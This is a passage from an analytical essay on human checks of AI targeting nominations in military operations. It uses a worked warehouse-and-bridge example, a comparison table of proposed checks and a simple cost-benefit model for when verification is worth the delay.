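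This has the advantage of putting human judgement where there is time for it. It also describes what senior officers already do, since generals don't supervise each gun. But armies developed mission command for human subordinates. Hepworth and colleagues compare its principles with what machines can do, and for several principles they answer "Yes and No", depending on the context. They describe trust between a commander and her subordinates as mutual, but a machine does not trust its commander.

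The proposal therefore depends on machines interpreting intent reliably, and there is little evidence that they can. It is safest when the commander can turn her intent into limits that software can check, such as a boundary on a map. A vaguer wish, such as sparing the town as far as possible, still leaves the machine to decide how much weight to give to protecting the town.

### One warehouse, seven checks

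Suppose the software nominates a warehouse beside a river bridge as an ammunition store, with 90 per cent confidence. The label comes from a six-year-old database record. Last week's satellite image shows lorries outside. An aid agency has kept grain there for two years, and the agency's website gives the address. The commander also wants to use the bridge next week, and the bomb the software recommends could damage it. The nomination therefore contains two errors, a false label and a weapon that conflicts with the commander's intent.

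The times in the table are rough guesses and cover only the moment of approval.

| Proposal | What it might catch | Time for the officer | Risk of unwarranted rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representational fit | The age of the record, if the screen has to show it | Seconds | Moderate, if many sound records are old |
| Inferential fit | The grain store, as a rival explanation | 10 minutes or more | Low, if the officer looks for new evidence |
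| Adaptive fit | The same error in later nominations | None | Low at first, higher if one mistake discredits all similar records |
| Reflection machine | Either error, if the officer thinks of it | 1 or 2 minutes | Moderate, because the doubt is general |
| Defeater | The grain store, if the software can read the website | Seconds, then a phone call | Depends on how many flags are false |
| CSET's measures | The old record, if the rules require a fresh check | None if staff check beforehand | Moderate, because one rule covers good and bad records |
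| Meaningful human command | The danger to the bridge | Almost none | Low, if the commander states the limit precisely |

Under the inferential test, the lorries in the satellite image should not change the officer's confidence that the site is an ammunition store if lorries are equally common at grain stores. They may still reassure her because they fit an ammunition store. She needs evidence that would differ between the two, such as blast walls or armed guards. A reflection machine could ask her for such evidence, which would be far more useful than asking whether she was sure.

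No single proposal reliably finds both errors. If a commander forbids damage to the bridge, the system may recommend a smaller bomb that spares the bridge but still destroys the grain. The defeater finds the aid agency but does not account for next week's advance. In practice, a headquarters would combine the proposals that are easiest to adopt: a visible date on each record, a stated limit on damage to the bridge, and a defeater that searches public sources. A person would still need to check old records, preferably before the operation.

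### Does checking lose battles?

The obvious objection is that an enemy who checks less will shoot first. Pfaff describes targeting as a contest in which each side is trying to hit the other and the faster side has an advantage. A target that appears without warning is especially hard to hit, because nobody has set aside weapons for it and it may soon move or hide. The U.S. Army's idea of "decision dominance" is to sense, understand, decide and act faster than the adversary. On this view, enemy artillery could be firing on the brigade during the ten minutes it spends considering rival explanations.

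The objection is sound for some targets and weak for others. Let *q* be the chance that a nomination is wrong, *c* the chance that a check would reveal this, and *d* the chance that the target gets away during the check. Let *V* be the value of destroying a real target and *H* the harm of striking a wrong one. The check is worth making when

*qcH* > (1 − *q*)*dV*.

Suppose one nomination in ten is wrong, the check finds 60 per cent of the errors, and a mistaken strike does five times as much harm as a correct one does good. The check is worthwhile as long as the chance of losing the target is below one third. A warehouse can't move, so the officer should check. A missile launcher with its engine running might have an even chance of escaping, and on these figures alone she should not wait. Whatever the result, she still has a legal duty to do all feasible checking. The calculation also assumes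 that she knows *q*, which she can learn only from the kind of testing and record-keeping that CSET recommends.

Speed can also make the errors more frequent. According to the Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know?*, when people receive information rapidly, they start making quick decisions with little review because they assume the machine has already vetted the answer. Pfaff adds that the advantage goes to the side that adapts faster, which is different from deciding faster. A headquarters can decide quickly and still waste its ammunition on decoys.

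Much of the delay is also avoidable. A staff can check fixed targets before the war and recheck the old records first. If an aircraft needs fifteen minutes to reach its target, an analyst can spend ten of them looking for contrary evidence without delaying the strike, provided that somebody can still call it off.

Software can also direct checks to where they are most useful. Suppose a headquarters receives 1,000 nominations a day, of which 50 are wrong, and a full check takes ten minutes. Checking them all would take 167 hours of work. If a defeater flags 150 nominations, including 35 of the wrong ones, checking only those takes 25 hours. Fifteen wrong nominations remain among the 850 without a flag, and officers may come to treat the absence of a flag as approval. The staff could also check 50 unflagged nominations at random each day, which would take about eight more hours and find, on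 average, about six of the missed errors a week. Finding those six would save few people directly, but it could show the engineers what kind of mistake the defeater overlooks.

A Patriot crew with twenty seconds left has no time to apply these proposals. Its commander has to prepare for possible system errors in advance by deciding where the battery may fire automatically, finding out which friendly aircraft will cross its sector, and drilling the crew on what to do when the battery's radar shows a missile that no other sensor has detected.
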